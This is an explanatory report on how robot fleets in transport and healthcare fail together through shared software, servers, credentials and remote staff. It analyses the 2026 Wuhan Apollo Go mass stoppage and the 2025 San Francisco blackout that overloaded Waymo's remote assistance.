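# Hijacked and Malfunctioning Robot Fleets in Transport and Healthcare

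## What robot fleets share and why they can fail together

A robot fleet is a group of machines that are run by one operator or supplied by one maker and depend on the same software, servers or control staff. Driverless taxis are the best-known example. Automated trains also run in fleets, as do the wheeled robots that carry meals, linen and medicines around hospitals. Pharmacies use machines that pick and pack drugs, and many hospital wards have automated dispensing cabinets, which store drugs and open when a nurse logs in.

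Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 3,000 cars in February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). In November it recalled about 4,500 because 11 cars had driven into closed freeway lanes since 1 October, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). Eleven incidents can lead to a recall of thousands of cars because the cars share their driving software, so the others might make the same mistake at other roadworks.

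### What the machines have in common

The most obvious thing that robots in a fleet share is their software version. Operators send new versions by radio or internet, in what engineers call an over-the-air update, which can spread a defect as fast as a fix. From 20 August 2025, Waymo's releases contained a defect that let cars drive past stopped school buses. The recall report at the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) lists 3,067 driving systems, 100% of them with the defect. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025) reported that Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes. Waymo had updated every car by 17 November.

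Robotaxis in a fleet also share detailed maps, which the company prepares in advance and the cars compare with what their sensors detect. Infobae identifies sudden roadworks as a weak spot because the map then no longer matches the street. Maps can also be part of a repair. Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems in May 2026 after finding that its cars might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. It had no final fix at that point, but every affected car had received new maps and tighter weather limits by 20 April (NHTSA, 2026).

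Cloud servers are computers in a data centre that the machines reach over a network. Some machines can carry on for a while without contact, but others need a server for every movement. The 96 two-armed robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) sent camera images to the cloud and waited for the next few motions to come back. All 96 reached their six servers through a single link. For vehicles on the road, the equivalent link is usually a mobile phone network, which the fleet's operator does not control.

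Login credentials are the passwords and digital keys that machines, technicians and servers use to prove their identity. If every machine accepts the same key, a thief who steals it can get into all of them. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), a theoretical paper about software agents rather than robots, measures this danger by a branching ratio, the average number of further agents that each compromised agent can reach. A single break-in can spread through the whole fleet if the ratio is above one, but tends to die out if it is below one.

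The last thing a fleet shares is its remote assistance staff, who respond to requests from driverless vehicles without steering them directly. At Waymo, an agent offers advice, which the driving system may use or reject. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars. If all 3,000 cars sent a request at the same moment and each request took five minutes to settle (an invented figure), the last car would wait about three and a half hours. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco did overload Waymo's remote staff, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation. Outsiders cannot work out how much spare capacity such teams normally have. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that seven companies answered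 a US senator's questions about remote staff, but none disclosed how often those staff step in.

### Faults, hijacks and outside shocks

A fault is a failure that nobody intends, such as a software error, a worn joint or a crashed server. In a hijack, an outsider gains the power to command or disable a machine. An outside shock is an event beyond the fleet, such as a flood or a power cut, that disrupts many machines even though none has broken or been attacked. These terms describe how trouble starts, but different causes can have the same effect. Cars that stop because a server crashed look the same as cars that stop because an intruder switched it off, and they block traffic either way.

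A vulnerability is a weakness that could let an outsider into a system. Researchers who find one, or who use it to take over their own test machine, have shown that a hijack is possible, but not that anyone has carried one out.

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when many machines fail together because they depend on the same thing. From the outside, the stoppage of more than a hundred robotaxis in Wuhan in March 2026 looks like one. A cascade is harm that spreads from the failed machines to people and services that do not use them, such as a bus stuck behind a stalled taxi or a ward waiting for a drug that the pharmacy machine has not packed.

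Designers prepare for failure in two broad ways. A fail-safe design goes to a state that its designers presume is harmless, usually a stop. A fail-operational design keeps working after a failure, perhaps more slowly or with fewer functions. For driverless vehicles, the stable stopped state is called the minimal risk condition, and a vehicle must reach it when it cannot continue its trip. The presumption that stopping is harmless can be wrong for a fleet. One taxi stopped at the kerb does little harm, but three hundred taxis that stop wherever they happen to be can close a city centre, even if each one behaves as designed.

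Two protections cover the whole fleet rather than individual machines. A verification layer is a separate check that must approve a command, update or dose before it takes effect. Compartmentalisation splits a fleet into parts so that a fault or intrusion in one part does not spread to the others.

Incidents in taxis, trains and pharmacies are hard to compare without a common set of questions. Five will do:

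- What triggered the failure?
- Which shared part carried it from one machine to many?
- What did each machine do?
- Who else did it affect?
- How did service come back?

The San Francisco floods of 18 November 2026, as reported in Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026), provide a short test of these questions. The trigger was an outside shock, heavy rain. The shared part was most likely the software's handling of standing water, though Waymo had not commented when Engadget published. Some cars stopped in the road and blocked intersections, and other drivers had to steer around them. One car told its rider to stay inside. Waymo paused service across the city at about 11 in the morning and promised to resume when the roads and the forecast improved. The answer about the shared part is the least certain, which is common because usually only the operator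 can inspect that part.

### A calculation with 1,000 cars

Sharing matters even when each machine is reliable, because independent faults almost never stop many machines at once. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, each car has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stalling in any given hour, independently of the others, and each stall lasts an hour. On average, one car is stalled at any time. Ten or more would be stalled at once about once in a thousand years, and the chance of 100 or more in a given hour is roughly 1 in 10¹⁶⁰.

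If all the cars also depend on one server that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each hour, and every car stops when it fails, each car's hourly chance of stalling rises from 0.0010 to 0.0011. A passenger would hardly notice the change, and an engineer looking at one car's record might not either. But the server fails once every 10,000 hours on average, so all 1,000 cars stop together about once every 14 months.

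The operator could instead use ten servers, each just as unreliable as the first and each serving 100 cars.

| Fleet of 1,000 cars | Chance that a given car stalls in an hour | Average number stalled | Mass stoppages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent stalls only | 0.0010 | 1.0 | Practically never |
| One shared server added | 0.0011 | 1.1 | All 1,000 cars, about every 14 months |
| Ten servers added, 100 cars each | 0.0011 | 1.1 | About 100 cars, every six weeks or so |

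Splitting the fleet across ten servers doesn't change the average number of stopped cars. It replaces one large stoppage with about ten small ones, which helps only if harm grows faster than the number of stopped cars. On city streets it probably does, since traffic can flow around a few stopped cars but not around hundreds. The servers must also be independent. If they run the same faulty release or draw on the same power supply, they can all fail together, and the second-to-last row of the table applies instead of the last.

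A bigger fleet is no safer from a server failure either. With 10,000 cars, the share stalled by independent faults stays close to one in a thousand, but the single server still stops the whole fleet once in 14 months and now strands ten times as many people. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* proves a general version of this for software agents, showing that the harm from a common shock does not average out as the fleet grows. The paper also derives an excess risk for fleets that have no shared part but whose members respond to one another differently as the state of the system changes. Dividing such a fleet into m separate groups reduces that excess only in proportion to 1/√m, so four groups halve it. These are theorems about a model that nobody has fitted to vehicles. But cars do interact when they block one another's way, and separate servers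 would not prevent that.

### Failures in a real fleet and a simulated one

There are few measurements of how robots fail as a fleet. *Learning from Fleet Experience* describes a run from 10:37 to 18:30, with an hour's break for lunch, in which 96 robots packed phones and accessories into boxes while a shared control program improved from the results. Engineers logged 30 fault incidents on 22 of the robots: 19 began in computing or networking, 9 in hardware such as joints, batteries and sensors, and 2 with a robot that was not ready to work. The computing and networking faults affected 18 robots and lasted a median of 15 minutes. The hardware faults affected only 6 robots and lasted a median of 8 minutes, although one lasted 72.

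The log also contains a small common-cause failure. A host computer ran out of memory, and robots 44 to 47 stopped within two minutes of each other. None of the four came back before the run ended. If incidents that began within two minutes of each other count as one, the 30 incidents become 19 separate events, one every 22 minutes. (That this number equals the count of computing and network faults is a coincidence.)

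The rest of the fleet kept working because the control system restarted only the failed robot's process. For the 14 events far enough from the lunch break and the ends of the run to allow a comparison, the engineers counted the work finished in the ten minutes before and after. Output afterward was 99% of the earlier level in the median case and never below 88%. The fleet lost 1.3% of its 660 robot-hours to faults. The engineers then replayed the log as if each event had forced all 96 robots to restart. A two-minute restart would have preserved 92% of the completed work, and a ten-minute restart 74%. Under that design, the loss also gets worse as the fleet grows, because a fleet twice as large has twice as many faults and each fault stops twice as many robots.

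This is good evidence that compartmentalisation can contain small faults, but almost no evidence about large ones. The run totalled less than seven working hours at one site, so a failure that happens once in 10,000 hours had less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring. Every robot also waited for the cloud before its next movement, so losing the single link would presumably have stopped them all.

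Robots that share software can also fail together without anything breaking, if they all meet a situation that the software handles badly. Pasch, Wiest and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOVAST*, measured how repeatable such failures are. They ran a simulated TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot, through 5,480 different scenes, 20 times each. The safety tests put obstacles on or near the robot's route, some of them appearing only one or two metres ahead. Of 10,065 failed safety runs, 9,463 (94%) came from scenes in which the robot failed all 20 times, so chance explains very little of these failures.

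Twenty repeats by one robot are a fair stand-in for twenty identical robots meeting the same scene, so the 94% figure matters for fleets. It should be discounted somewhat because Pasch and colleagues loaded the safety tests with hard scenes and used a strict criterion. They treated each square obstacle as a circle drawn through its corners, so a robot that passes the flat side of a large box with 20 centimetres to spare still fails. In their other two sets of tests, far fewer failures came from scenes that failed every time, with 33% where they degraded the robot's sensor data and 35% where they measured how closely it kept to the best path. The 94% is therefore not an estimate for robots in service, but it does show that failures can repeat almost perfectly when the scene itself is the cause. A city-wide power cut or flood puts hundreds of identical cars into much the same scene within minutes.

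### What crash rates can and cannot show

Sharing is also why fleets improve. In the phone-packing task, experience from 96 robots raised the success rate from 79.2% to 98.3%, while experience from 16 robots raised it only to 86.7%. The best argument for robotaxis is their strong crash record.

The latest figures come from Waymo itself and cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Its cars were in 0.01 crashes with serious injury or death per million miles, 95% fewer than the 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes with any reported injury, the rates were 0.67 for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers. The company draws the human rates from police records, adjusts them for where in each city its cars drive, and raises the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes. It publishes the data for others to check and acknowledges that no comparison is perfect.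 It does not yet have enough miles to report deaths separately.

An outside check found a smaller but still large difference. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. It found 64 over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had. Smart Cities Dive reported the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises an earlier comparison over 7.1 million miles, in which the robotaxis had 80% fewer injury crashes. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, who wrote the study behind the institute's figures, *Rise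 of the machines* (2026), limit their results to the vehicles they examined.

These crash rates provide little evidence about simultaneous failure, partly because Waymo counts an unexpected stop only if another vehicle then hits the car. If a stopped car delays an ambulance by ten minutes, the rate doesn't change. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40% less often than cars with human drivers, which is somewhat reassuring about collisions, but a stopped car can block a street without being hit.

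A rate per mile also doesn't show when crashes happened. Waymo's figures imply about 180 injury crashes in 271.3 million miles. If a bad update caused another 100 in a single hour, the rate would rise from 0.67 to about 1.04 per million miles, a modest change that would still leave it 72% below the human figure. Defects that last for one software release are diluted in the same way, because the comparison pools the miles of all releases. The comparison also leaves out freeways, which Waymo stopped using in November 2026 after California banned it from them, as Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026) reported.

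Measuring simultaneous failure would require recording how many machines were out of action at once, for how long, and how close together they were. For most robotaxi companies, outsiders cannot calculate even a crash rate per mile, because US rules require the companies to report crashes but not mileage, and IIHS found that only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless miles.

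## Wuhan, March 2026: over a hundred robotaxis stop at once

On the evening of Tuesday, 31 March 2026, about a hundred driverless taxis stopped in traffic at nearly the same time in Wuhan, a large city in central China. They belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese search engine company Baidu, whose driverless cars had carried passengers in the city since August 2022. A ten-kilometre ride cost 4 to 16 yuan, compared with 18 to 30 in an ordinary taxi, according to *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (Wang Tiemei, 2026).

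### The evening of 31 March

Wuhan's traffic police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The first cars had probably stopped about 15 minutes earlier. In City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*, a woman named Zhou said she boarded at around 8:30 and her car stopped a little more than ten minutes later. A man named Lu said at about 10:40 that he had been stuck for nearly two hours.

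The police statement did not include the number of cars. The usual figure of at least 100 comes from a traffic officer in a video by the Shanghai news outlet The Paper. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, relayed this from Reuters. Shuzhi Yanjiushe's commentary *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published 100 days later, put the number at 80 to 100.

The share of the fleet that stopped is also unclear. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* reported more than 1,000 Apollo Go cars in Wuhan, a figure that a machine-written digest on Caixin's page dates to late 2024. Sing Tao Headline's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026) reported about 400. A hundred cars would be a tenth of the larger fleet or a quarter of the smaller one. Either way, many cars may have been unaffected or parked at the time.

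The cars' locations made the stoppage worse. Sina's *萝卜快跑“趴窝”三个月后* (2026) reported that cars stopped on the Third Ring Road, which is an urban expressway, and on the Taizi Lake and Baishazhou bridges. TechNode reported that some stood in the fast lane or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing.

Lu's car was on an elevated part of the Third Ring Road, with trucks passing on both sides. He repeatedly called the number on the rear-seat screen, and his video shows that the system disconnected each call. He eventually reached customer service on an ordinary hotline. The agent promised to send a specialist, but nobody had come after nearly an hour, so he called the police. Officers and an Apollo Go driver led him off the road at about 11 p.m. Zhou waited an hour and a half until traffic police happened to pass, and the specialist she was waiting for never came. Apollo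 Go charged her the full fare.

FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026) repeats a Red Star News account of a passenger who had less trouble. His car stopped just after turning a corner, and a message on the screen said staff would arrive within five minutes. After ten minutes he pressed the SOS button, and an agent answered within about twenty seconds. The agent blamed the network and offered a refund, and the passenger opened the door and walked away.

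Police said that nobody was injured, but reports disagree on whether there were any collisions. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang Zhen, 2026) described online videos of Apollo Go cars being hit from behind, and *The day the robotaxis froze* (Tech Brew, 2026) also mentioned some collisions. *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan* (Infobae, 2026), a dispatch from the Spanish agency EFE, said there were no accidents. Given the videos, minor collisions are more likely than none, and they would be consistent with the police statement that nobody was injured.

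### Why an open door was not a safe exit

The traffic officer in The Paper's video said the doors worked, and the passenger who stopped near a corner used his. On the expressways, though, the doors opened onto moving traffic. Anyone leaving a car in the fast lane at night would have had to cross at least one lane in front of drivers who did not expect a pedestrian.

Reaching the edge of an elevated road would not have solved the problem, because such roads have few ways down. HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？* (2026) reported that Lu's car drove itself to the shoulder after nearly two hours, but he stayed inside because he would not have known where to walk.

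The cars' messages also discouraged people from leaving. Zhou's car kept warning her not to open the door, and Red Star News reported that another car's screen told the passenger to stay inside with the seat belt fastened. This is sensible advice for a few minutes beside fast traffic, but it depends on help arriving, because a passenger who stays is sitting in an obstacle that another driver may hit. At 80 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 70 metres to stop. A driver following a truck may have less than that if the truck swerves around a stalled taxi at the last moment.

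The police correctly said that passengers got out safely, but some on the expressways needed an escort. An escape plan for an expressway needs either a place for the car to stop out of traffic or a crew that can close a lane.

### What police, the press and industry sources say about the cause

In a statement early on 1 April, the police preliminarily attributed the stoppage to a "system failure" but were still investigating the exact cause, Zhang Dongfang reported for the news site ECNS. That term could cover a crashed server, a bad update or a broken connection.

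Two later press accounts were more specific, but neither cited an investigator or a document. Ifeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) referred to a fault in the cloud system. Shuzhi Yanjiushe wrote that losing contact with Baidu's cloud platform had triggered the cars' minimal risk strategy, which made them stop where they were.

The remaining explanations are informed guesses. Zhu Xichan, a professor of automotive engineering at Tongji University in Shanghai, thought the cars were more likely to have lost their connection to the cloud than to have had a driving software failure. He believed a safety mechanism then stopped every car in the affected area. An unnamed industry source told The Paper that an unexpected condition had probably triggered a safety self-check. According to HK01, which relayed the remark, the source considered such a stop a deliberate protective strategy.

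These explanations are compatible, since a car could lose its connection, fail its self-check as a result and stop. Passengers' accounts also suggest this. After about half an hour, an automated voice in Lu's car attributed the stop to a "network issue". The car later moved to the shoulder by itself, so its sensors, motors and driving software were presumably working.

None of this explains why the connection would have failed. A general mobile phone outage seems unlikely, because passengers phoned the police from the stranded cars and at least one SOS call went through. The fault was more probably in Baidu's servers or the data link to them. This evidence is weak, however, because the cars may use a different network from their passengers' phones, and voice calls may take a different route from driving data.

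The stoppage would count as a fault if a Baidu server crashed, or as an outside shock if the failure was at a telephone company. None of the published accounts describes an intruder, and the police wording suggests a fault, so that is the best provisional label.

Neither Baidu, which could settle the matter, nor the authorities had published a cause by 5 September, according to FintecDaily, although an official at Wuhan's transport bureau had promised on 2 April that the findings would be made public. There still seems to have been no explanation by mid-November, when Baidu's founder, Robin Li, spoke at a meeting of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum. He said Apollo Go's safety record was about ten times that of human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026). Even if that is correct, a record based on crashes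 would barely reflect a mass stoppage like the one in Wuhan.

### Why a hundred stops are worse than one

Stopping is often the right response to an unknown fault in a single car, because the car does less damage standing still than moving. The operator can then send someone to collect it.

Suppose each stop on a fast road carries a 1% chance of a rear-end collision (an invented figure), which an engineer might accept for a rare event. A hundred independent stops would then carry a 63% chance of at least one collision. That chance is the same whether the stops happen at once or over a year, so the number of stops alone does not explain why a simultaneous failure is worse.

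Part of the explanation is that remote assistance staff and recovery crews get more requests than they can handle at once. The crews must also drive through the congestion that the stopped cars have caused. An overloaded call centre could explain Lu's rejected calls, although the fault that stopped the cars may also have cut off the calls.

Drivers can avoid one blocked road by taking another route, but not if other taxis have blocked that route as well. As a queue on an expressway grows, more drivers come upon stationary traffic unexpectedly.

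Zhu's remedy was for the cars to leave the expressway, park at the roadside and tell passengers to get out before contacting the operator. A car would have to be fail-operational, meaning able to keep driving without the cloud, for the several minutes it needed to reach a better place to stop. The risk is that a car with a serious internal fault might also keep going. The self-check would therefore have to distinguish a lost connection, which leaves the car able to see and steer, from a failed sensor or computer, which may not. If the Wuhan cars had only lost their connection, stopping in the fast lane was the wrong response even for one car, and the size of the fleet made the consequences worse.

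A draft mandatory national standard, completed on 16 June, takes a similar approach. It allows remote assistance but does not let the driving system depend on it, according to Wang Tiemei. If communication fails, the car must come to a safe stop using its own systems. The rule's effect depends largely on how strictly the tests define a safe stop, since the cars in Wuhan apparently did stop by themselves.

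### From Wuhan to the rest of the industry

Apollo Go's customer service told Wang Zhen that operations in Wuhan had resumed, but this was wrong or very short-lived, because on 1 April customer service also confirmed that the company had stopped taking orders throughout the city. Apollo Go suspended service in other cities as well. By late June, Wang Tiemei found the service running again in Suzhou, Chongqing, Chengdu and Shenzhen but not in Nanjing or Hefei. In Wuhan, residents had found rows of the cars under covers in car parks.

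On 14 April, two weeks after the outage, the national ministries responsible for industry, public security and transport ordered local authorities to inspect their road tests and correct any problems, according to the People's Government of Hunan Province's *China Urges Orderly Road Testing of Intelligent Connected Vehicles* (2026). Reuters' *Robotaxi Incident Prompts China to Recheck Smart Car Road Tests* (2026) linked the order to the Wuhan outage.

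A stricter measure became known on 29 April, when Bloomberg reported that China had stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles. Bloomberg cited unnamed sources, and the ministries did not answer its questions. According to the report, which The Star published as *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, companies could not add robotaxis, start new test projects or expand to new cities.

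The stopped cars had first affected other drivers on the same roads. The freeze then caused a second cascade, through the permit system, to companies whose cars had not failed. Pony AI and WeRide, two Chinese rivals of Baidu, both said their services were running normally, but their shares fell. Bloomberg reported a drop of about 2%, while Sing Tao Headline's *百度「萝卜快跑」停驶事故后* (2026) gave an afternoon reading of 7.6% and 6.0%.

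There is a reasonable case for including Baidu's rivals in the freeze. If their fleets also respond to a lost connection by stopping in their lane, adding cars would make the next stoppage larger. The freeze also left existing services running. But Pony AI and WeRide could hardly show that they didn't have Baidu's problem when nobody had published what it was. That lack of information probably caused some of the harm to them, although regulators may have known more than they disclosed.

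The industry-wide review ended in late June. Permitting then gradually resumed in some cities, according to a Bloomberg report of 23 July carried by The Straits Times, *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). One of the first permits went to Momenta, another Chinese company, for trials in Shenzhen. By late October, the carmaker Xpeng had a licence to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026).

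Wuhan residents began seeing Apollo Go cars on the streets again in early July, some with a safety driver inside. By 3 August passengers could order rides in three districts, Hanyang, Caidian and the economic development zone. FintecDaily reported that customers in the development zone completed trips, while some in Caidian waited a long time without getting a car. On 18 August Apollo Go updated the risk notice in its app. The notice describes the technology as still being tested and lists network faults, lost communication, hacking and power failures as known risks, which passengers accept by ordering a ride.

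## San Francisco, December 2025: a power cut overloads the robotaxis' remote staff

On Saturday, 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's robotaxis began stopping at intersections and in traffic lanes. The company suspended its service early that evening. Unlike the cars in Wuhan, which had probably lost contact with their servers, Waymo's cars could still request remote assistance, but the staff could not respond fast enough.

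The trigger came from outside the robotaxi fleet, at a substation owned by the utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E). No account describes an intruder or a breakdown in the cars.

Most of what outsiders know about the fleet's behaviour that day comes from Waymo. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, questioned the company at a conference on 9 January 2026. Waymo's representative declined to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. In a 30 January filing, Waymo (2026) gave the commission a timeline and a count of stops, but still not the number of cars that had stopped.

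### From noon to 11 p.m.

Some traffic lights had failed by noon, according to the filing. The main blackout seems to have begun at about 2:30 p.m., based on a news report that Lightsource reposted. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began calling cars back to their depot, but only because its own buildings had lost power. An hour later, it told the San Francisco Chronicle that its cars were still serving the city.

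At about 5 p.m., requests to the remote staff rose far above their usual volume. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor, Daniel Lurie, texted Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, that a Waymo car was keeping a fire engine from reaching a fire on Grant Avenue. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55, but the mayor apparently didn't learn this at once. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), a reprint of a Chronicle report, quotes a text Mawakana sent him at 8:24 p.m., saying that all the locations were clear and apologising for the "disconnect". Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still off.

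City officials say the trouble started earlier. Mary Ellen Carroll, who directs the city's Department of Emergency Management, testified that problems with the cars began "almost immediately", The Voice of San Francisco reported. The report on Lightsource includes a complaint about a stalled Waymo at Divisadero Street and Geary Boulevard moments after the blackout started. Waymo's filing lists no "notable issues" in the first hours. Both versions could be true if a few cars stopped during the afternoon and the remote staff fell behind only at five. In that case, the company had a faint warning more than two hours before the backlog formed.

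### From a dark signal to a standing car

A Waymo car treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then takes a turn. It often crosses without help, but sometimes, particularly in a blackout, it first sends a request for remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The request joins a queue, and the car waits until an agent answers. This is normally quick, but on 20 December it took longer, so some cars remained at the intersections and added to the congestion.

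Waymo introduced the confirmation check out of caution in its early days, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post the company published three days after the blackout. The check had worked well in smaller outages. But the number of confirmations a fleet needs grows with the number of cars that reach dead traffic signals at the same time, and 829 Waymos drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

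An example with invented rates shows how quickly such a queue can grow. Suppose that 70 agents, about as many as Waymo had on duty in February 2026, each settle one request a minute. Hardly any car waits if 60 requests arrive each minute, but if 100 arrive, the backlog grows by 30 a minute. After 20 minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and the newest will wait more than eight and a half minutes (600 ÷ 70) for an agent.

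Less than five minutes into the surge, the queue reaches 140 requests and the wait reaches two minutes. A fleet that has coped for hours can therefore start blocking streets when demand modestly exceeds capacity, which fits Waymo's timeline. Even if requests then fell back to 40 a minute, the agents would need another 20 minutes to clear the backlog of 600.

The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because a waiting car doesn't send new requests. With 829 cars in the area, requests would slow down long before 600 cars stood still. The calculation shows why the delays came suddenly, but it can't be used to estimate how long they were.

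### Why 1,593 stops are not 1,593 cars

California defines a stoppage event as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which a driverless vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo logged 1,593 of them in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Only 829 Waymos were in the area, so the average was 1.9 stops per car, though some cars may have stopped many times and others not at all. Several accounts mistook the number of stops for the number of cars. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

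More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, so at most 63 ended with someone retrieving the car. Some of those cars had already parked out of the way.

Waymo added that the count includes stops unrelated to dark signals, such as those caused by jams, erratic drivers or a stationary vehicle ahead, and that some cars may have received help they did not need. These are fair objections to using 1,593 as a measure of failed crossings, especially as the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They are less convincing as a defence of the fleet, because the backlog could also have caused stops that Waymo lists under "other causes". If a Waymo stood for five minutes behind another Waymo that was waiting for an answer, for example, the company could list the stop that way.

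The count also doesn't show how long each car stood still. Each stop lasted at least two minutes, so the 1,593 stops add up to at least 53 hours, and the true total could be several times that. The commission had asked about duration, but Waymo gave no figures beyond the two-minute threshold. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, its representatives again declined to disclose how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, according to SFCTA.

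### What the city's emergency crews found

San Francisco's supervisors, the members of its legislature, called that hearing to compare the company's version with that of the emergency services.

| | Waymo | City officials |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the trouble | About 5 p.m. | "Almost immediately" |
| Cars moved by hand | 62 by its own crews or tow trucks, 2 by first responders | At least 63, at least 2 of them by first responders |
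| Emergency crews obstructed | A "small number of instances" | An ambulance delayed, firefighters blocked at two fires |
| First responder hotline | Slow answers because of the surge in requests | 31 calls, one of them on hold for 53 minutes |

The two sides mostly agree on the numbers, but the city's account also describes the effects of a few of the stops. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. The crew on its way to the substation spent several minutes getting past a stuck car, according to GSMinfo's summary of the Fast Company investigation. These are cascading failures, and an average over 1,593 stops would hide them.

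Delays on the telephone made each blockage harder to clear, because firefighters have to reach Waymo before they can ask it to move a car remotely. According to GSMinfo, dispatchers spent a total of nearly three hours on the line. A state law that took effect in July 2026 requires robotaxi companies to answer such calls within 30 seconds. Passengers also had trouble getting through. Fortune (2025) reported that an engineer named Riva, whose car had stopped, tried to reach Waymo's customer support for about three minutes, then gave up and walked. The company's remote assistance, emergency services hotline and rider support were all short of staff that evening because the power cut had sent each of them a surge of requests.

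Futurism reported that police officers helped clear cars from at least four intersections by phoning Waymo, calling a tow truck or moving the cars themselves. Carroll complained that first responders were becoming "default roadside assistance", and Waymo's representatives accepted that this should not be first responders' job. Calls to 911 rose by 40% that day, but the blackout would have caused many of them even without robotaxis on the streets.

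### Waymo's remedies and what critics make of them

By the end of January, Waymo had made two changes aimed at the backlog. Its staff now receive an alert when requests about dead traffic signals spike. They can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context so they send fewer requests. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, told the hearing that cars with this information "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals, according to Frances Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*.

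The second change is more powerful. In the queue example, the message would only have to cut requests from 100 a minute to below 70 to stop the backlog from growing. An alert, by contrast, only saves time, and does so only if somebody acts on it.

Philip Koopman, a professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune that the jams were an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not deal with so many cars that needed help at once. The cars' software did not seem to him to have failed. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars had trouble. Waymo says it did so about 55 minutes after the surge began. In the example, the wait for help exceeds two minutes within the first five minutes.

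An alert allows an earlier suspension, but a manager still has to order it before knowing whether the problem will pass, and suspending the service leaves riders without a car. After a suspension, the cars must still finish their trips and then park or drive to a depot, in this case through the same dark intersections.

Waymo's conduct in November 2026 suggests that it has become quicker to suspend service. During the storm of 18 November it had watched the forecast for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road, but at least five still got stuck in flooded streets. Staff needed half an hour to move one of them, with a passenger aboard, into the right-hand lane, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). When more storms approached five days later, Waymo talked to the mayor and paused its service at 4 a.m., according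 to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). This is close to what Koopman had asked for. But forecasters had seen those storms coming, whereas a substation fire comes without warning, as does an earthquake, Koopman's example of what might stop thousands of robotaxis in the road.

William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended Waymo's performance and argued that the cars could have kept moving if they had not needed the extra confirmation. The regional message is a step towards his position, but it also removes a human check when the streets are most disorderly. The added risk depends on how often agents would have prevented a bad crossing, and neither the filing nor the blog post gives a figure for that. Agents also make mistakes. In January 2026 one wrongly told a Waymo that it could pass a school bus in Austin,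 according to a preliminary finding of the National Transportation Safety Board reported by The Texas Tribune (2026).

The message is also another point of failure that the cars share. If staff marked the wrong district by mistake, every car there could drop the check at the same time. If the blackout also took down the mobile network, the message might not arrive.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, most of which he wrote before Waymo had explained itself, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith offered possible explanations that he labelled as speculation. The cars might have lost their connection or rejected the advice they received, or the company might have handled an excess of requests badly. Waymo's account supports the last of these, at least in that there was an excess of requests.

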